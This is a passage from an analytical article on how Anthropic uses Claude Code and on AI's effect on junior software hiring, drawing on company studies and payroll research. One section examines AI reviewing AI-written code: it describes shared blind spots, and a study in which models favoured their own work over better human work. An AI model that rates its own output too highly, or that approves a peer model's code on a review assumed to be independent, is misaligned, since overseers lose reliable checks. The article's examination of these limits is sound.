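This broadly supports Krieger's 2025 forecast that people would still come up with the ideas but no longer type the code themselves. But it is a vendor's study of its own customers, and its classifier is another model. It also leaves out sessions where nobody is there to respond, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of use. A standing assignment through Claude Tag could well be such a session, and the user's share of the planning is presumably lower there. The 70% may be too high even for the sessions the study covers, because choices Claude made are left out of the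 count if both the engineer and the classifier missed them.

### Claude as a check on Claude

Cherny attributes more of the checking to Claude than Krieger does. Fortune paraphrased Cherny as saying that Claude Code was fully writing, reviewing and security-scanning itself. Krieger, the same summer, called his own reviews "Claude-powered" but "still human-driven". Whether one Claude is an independent check on another matters more as people read less of the code.

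Claude's review of code written by another copy of Claude can't be fully independent, because the two copies have the same training and are likely to share some blind spots. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that ten of every hundred changes contain a serious bug. A reviewer who misses one bug in five, whatever its cause, lets two through. But if five of the ten bugs come from a misunderstanding that the reviewing Claude shares, it misses those five and one of the others, so six get through. The review is still worth doing because it catches four bugs, but anyone who assumed independence would have expected only two to get through.

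A model may also overrate its own work. On 17 November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six recent models on tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a reason to doubt Claude's approval of code that another Claude wrote, although Epoch AI did not study code review, and choosing between two finished pieces of work is different from searching one of them for bugs.

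There is still a good case for a separate reviewer. A fresh copy of Claude hasn't spent an hour on the approach it is judging, and engineers can instruct it to look for faults rather than finish the job. It can catch slips, such as a forgotten security check, that the first copy would have recognised if it had looked again. It can also run the code, and a failed test is evidence whichever model wrote the test. So Krieger's demand that Claude try out a feature before opening a pull request is more useful than asking it to reread its work.

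Earlier research cited by Newman and colleagues found that comments from human and AI reviewers complement each other. That favours using both, but AI often reviews alone. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) looked at public repositories and found that, of the agent-written pull requests with any recorded review, 58% had only agent reviewers and 8% had only human reviewers.

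## Software jobs and the hiring of new graduates

Reviewing an agent's work takes judgement that most beginners lack. Many engineers acquired that judgement by writing small pieces of code on request, work that agents now do. Krieger said in May 2025 that this change was already affecting whom he wanted to hire, and the share of juniors among Anthropic's technical hires has since fallen by two-thirds. In the United States, job prospects for young workers have worsened in the occupations most exposed to AI, but economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused.

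### What Krieger told Hard Fork

Krieger discussed hiring most fully in *The A.I. Jobpocalypse + Building at Anthropic with Mike Krieger*, the 30 May 2025 episode of the New York Times technology podcast Hard Fork. The hosts, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, asked him whether early-career professionals were heading for a "wipeout".

Krieger replied that Anthropic's most experienced engineers had become "orchestrators" who delegated work to several copies of Claude Code at once. They would once have given some of that work to a new engineer, he said, though coding was only part of a new engineer's job. Earlier in the interview he had described a task of this kind. When Instagram changed how its app communicated with its servers, the team converted one part as a demonstration, and about 20 engineers then spent a month converting the rest. Today, he said, he would show Claude the converted part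 and ask it to do the rest.

Anthropic had tended to hire engineers at IC5 and above. The IC grades rank engineers who don't manage others, and Krieger described IC5 as the level of someone who has been doing the job for a few years. He had "some hesitancy" about hiring new graduates, partly because Anthropic wasn't developed enough as an organisation to run a really good internship programme and help people settle in, and partly because the role seemed likely to change over the next few years. The first reason applies to many young companies and has nothing to do with AI. The second is a forecast, and Krieger did not say that Claude could already do a new engineer's job.

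He also made an exception, saying Anthropic would "of course" take on someone at IC3 or IC4 who was extremely good at using Claude. Business Insider attributed this to a company spokesperson, which would make it sound like a later correction, but in the recording Krieger says it himself, straight after he mentions his hesitancy. The exception may not help new graduates much. They start at IC3 at some large technology companies, but Krieger didn't say where they would start at Anthropic.

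The hosts then relayed a listener's complaint, asking Krieger why people should root for someone who is coming to take their jobs and doesn't know what happens after that. He answered that "for as long as possible" he wanted to build products that augment people's work, but he doubted that AI would keep that role forever. He thought AI was years away from running a company because it lacked long-term judgement. He wanted a public discussion of new jobs and the safety net to start now.

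That answer was candid, but it offers workers little protection. A product can augment one person's work and reduce demand for another's, as Krieger had just shown when he described senior engineers on his staff no longer passing certain tasks to new engineers.

### Later remarks and his colleagues' forecasts

In an episode of Silicon Valley Girl recorded that August, Krieger gave only the reason unrelated to AI, that Anthropic hadn't had a summer internship programme and so had "tended less" to hire people fresh out of college. He looked for candidates who built prototypes in their spare time and brought them to the interview. He also advised young people to learn to think in terms of systems, which he considered more important than learning a particular programming language.

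By the summer of 2026 Krieger sounded more optimistic. Pelivanovic, in *Instagram's Co-Founder Says He Doesn't Review Every Line of Code Anymore*, reported from the AI Engineer conference that Krieger did not expect AI to replace developers or threaten startups. This is the reporter's paraphrase, so Krieger may have put it less firmly. He argued that finding a real problem and a product people will adopt had always been harder than writing the code, and that a small team could now test three or four versions of a product in the time it once took to build one. This is consistent with his hesitancy in 2025, because the software profession can do well while hiring fewer beginners.

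Amodei's forecast was much more pessimistic: in May 2025 he predicted that AI could automate up to half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Fortune, 2025). When the Hard Fork hosts brought up the prediction, Krieger neither endorsed nor disputed the number. He said that Anthropic was well placed to raise such questions publicly.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, made a point closer to Krieger's about hiring. He told the magazine Reason that the company was hiring more people with a lot of experience "because the returns on intuition are much greater than before". An experienced researcher used to need a large team to run experiments, and Claude now does much of that work. Clark also thought AI might bring both very fast economic growth and a jump in unemployment of the kind normally seen in a recession. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers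 anymore thanks to AI*, goes further than the remarks the article quotes, since a company can hire more senior people and still need junior ones.

In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Cherny told Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, that the title "software engineer" could start to disappear by the end of 2026, as designers and managers began to produce code too. He expected some companies to need fewer engineers and others many more, and said his own team was hiring as fast as it could. He predicted "100 times more engineers than there are today", but he was counting everyone who uses agents to write code, so the figure is of little use for predicting jobs. He told new computer science graduates that entry-level jobs still existed, and urged the entrepreneurial ones to start a company.

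### Whom Anthropic hired

In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It found that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring and that hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement than before. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study's main figures, which show that since early 2025 juniors had gone from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff.

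The company had also tripled in size over the past year, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. If the technical departments grew at the same rate, every 100 employees at the start, including 21 juniors, would have become 300 at the end, including 42 juniors. The number of juniors would have doubled while their share fell from 21% to 14%. The company would therefore have added experienced people much faster than beginners, but it would still have been hiring beginners.

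The dates suggest that Krieger's hesitancy in May 2025 about hiring new graduates was an early sign of a change that most Anthropic teams made later. In early 2025, shortly before he described the company's preference for experienced engineers, more than a quarter of its technical hires were junior. Job postings for juniors fell most sharply from December 2025. Wallstreetcn reports that core technical teams began to talk of needing fewer juniors in January 2026, and that by April engineering and research teams were systematically giving junior posts less weight.

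The best evidence that AI drove the change is a staff survey from April 2026, in which about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, though most managers did not. Anthropic had also become famous and rich enough to attract experienced engineers who might have ignored it two years earlier, and a company that triples in a year has little time to train anyone. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A report that Claude does the work of junior staff is also good advertising for Claude. Anthropic's commercial interest is more of a reason to doubt the explanation than the counts, which come from employment records.

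Anthropic still had no internships in late November 2026, according to its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. Krieger had cited the lack of an internship programme eighteen months earlier, when the company was much smaller. Its absence now looks more like a choice than a sign of the company's immaturity. The same page welcomes people who never went to college, but a 2026 software engineer posting described by Moneywise asked for about five years' experience.

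Most of the company's temporary programmes also favour people who are already established. The Residency advertised in November 2026 is for professors, technical founders and senior engineers, and pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. In its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* listing, Anthropic asks for a finished or nearly finished doctorate, or equivalent research experience. The Anthropic Fellows Program does take people new to AI research.

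Claude Corps, a much larger scheme for beginners, places 1,000 people at American nonprofits for a year. Anthropic has committed an initial $150 million to it (*Introducing Claude Corps*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic is spending $150M to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits* that fellows earn $85,000 each and don't need a degree. But they work for the nonprofits, and their formal employer is CodePath, an education charity, so the programme creates no junior jobs at Anthropic.

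### Young workers in the payroll data

Anthropic is one unusual company. The most detailed evidence on the wider labour market comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's data to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and measures how employment in each group had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

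Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The shortfall arose because employers hired fewer young people, with no sign that they were letting more go. It persisted when the researchers left out technology firms and computer occupations, so it isn't limited to software.

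The paper's headline figure for the gap has risen with each version. It was 13% in August 2025, 16% when Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) revised the paper that November, and 19% a year after the first version. The 19% isn't directly comparable with the two earlier figures, which come from a statistical model that adjusts for events at individual firms. The simpler method behind the 19% puts the gap at 15% in July 2025, so it has widened more slowly than the headline figures suggest.

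The 15% also limits how much of the gap can be attributed to Krieger's orchestrators, the engineers who run several agents at once. Most of today's gap already existed in July 2025, when Claude Code had been public for only about five months. Too few engineers had worked this way, for too short a time, to have caused most of it, though chatbots and older coding assistants may have contributed.

The type of use seems to matter as well. Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, and was flat or rising where they use AI to help with their own work. This fits Krieger's hope that products that augment people's work would do less harm. But he also forecast that engineers would delegate more and more, which is the type of use associated with falling employment.

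### Interest rates, over-hiring and studies that find less

Higher interest rates are an obvious rival explanation, because they make expansion more expensive and companies that cut back often stop hiring first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed. Employment of young workers had grown 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed that figure. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) accepts that rates affect employment overall but finds little evidence that they explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked.

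Many companies hired too many people during the pandemic and later cut back. If that were the only cause, exposed occupations should have returned roughly to their earlier position. According to the payroll study, they had done so by November 2022 and then fell below it.

Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. When the researchers adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap shrank from 18 points to 9. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, and the margin of error included zero. Perhaps something else went wrong for graduates at about the same time. Or AI may be best at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than at ADP's clients, and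 the researchers call their findings descriptive rather than causal.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no clear effect. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, and found that unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026. Nor did it rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. The result held when they added people who wanted a job but didn't meet the official definition of unemployed.

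Both findings can be true, because a computer science graduate who ends up working in a shop counts as employed in the household survey but is missing from software in the payroll data. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), partly supports this reading. Graduates from the majors most exposed to AI initially earned 13% less, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Their initial employment was also 5 percentage points lower, which is harder to reconcile with Fairlie and Wu, although a change confined to a few majors could be too small to see in an average over all graduates.

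In November 2026 RAISE US, which former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo helped to found, and the Burning Glass Institute reported that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the missing workers were never hired, which matches the payroll study. But the estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued for seven more years, through a pandemic and a sharp rise in interest rates. The report lists higher rates and the end of pandemic hiring as possible causes. It also found that the entry-level share of postings in industries that use AI widely was only 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, and that this share barely changed in the economy as a whole.

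However, the most recent numbers show that job openings rose in October 2026 to their highest rate since May 2024, led by finance and professional services, both of which are vulnerable to AI (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). But the hiring rate held steady, so the new openings had not yet turned into more jobs.

AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in exposed occupations, but nobody has established by how much. Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years goes far beyond anything in the data so far, though more than three of those years remain. Anthropic's researchers found limited evidence of an effect, apart from a 14% slowdown in the hiring of 22-to-25-year-olds. *The Entry Point Is Closing* suggests that companies may believe the forecast enough to stop hiring juniors before AI can replace them.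 Krieger's remark about a role likely to shift "in the next few years" is an example of that reasoning.

### Who becomes the experienced reviewer

If companies stop hiring beginners, they will eventually run out of people experienced enough to check what Claude produces. The Hard Fork hosts made a version of this objection before Krieger joined them. Roose recalled that writing routine stories about company earnings in his first journalism job was dull but taught him to read an earnings statement. Newton said entry-level jobs were the part of the career ladder about to be "hacked off with a chainsaw".

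The size of the problem depends on how far hiring falls. If careers last 40 years and the same number of people normally start each year, five years without any beginners would leave the profession an eighth smaller, with nobody who had less than five years' experience. Hiring a fifth fewer beginners over those five years would shrink it by only 2.5%. The payroll data look much more like the second case, so a general shortage of senior engineers is not imminent. A single company that hires almost no juniors could still lose the habit of training them.

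Krieger partly answered this objection. He saw a continuing role for less experienced people who use AI to become as productive as a senior engineer, but said they would then need to find mentors. Without mentors, he said, they might spend seven hours "to the wrong end", or build something nobody could maintain a year later. He took the objection seriously, since he accepted that Claude supplies speed and not wisdom. But beginners need a job before a colleague can mentor them, and mentoring takes time from senior people, whose attention is already the bottleneck.

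Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for Claude Code, said the team had introduced pair-programming lunches after work with agents began to feel lonely. A company spokesperson told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees' work a 'lonely experience'*, that pairing used to mean working through a hard problem together and is now more about seeing how a colleague uses the tools. This is useful to engineers who already have judgement, but the change may be a loss for beginners, because working through a hard problem beside someone better is one of the main ways to acquire judgement.

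Cherny doubts that the old skills need preserving. His grandfather programmed with punch cards, and programmers have since moved on from machine code and assembly language without much regret. The comparison is limited, though, because programmers who gave up assembly language could rely on compilers, which translate code by fixed rules. Cherny himself says that Claude still makes mistakes in large and complicated codebases, and someone has to recognise them.

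Claude may learn to do that before any shortage arrives. An engineer who starts in 2026 will not have five years' experience until 2031, and models have improved so quickly that a company could reasonably bet on not needing that person. If the bet fails, the company can't quickly train a replacement with that much experience. It could still hire engineers whom other companies have trained, as Anthropic does now, but this gives each company a reason to leave the training to others.
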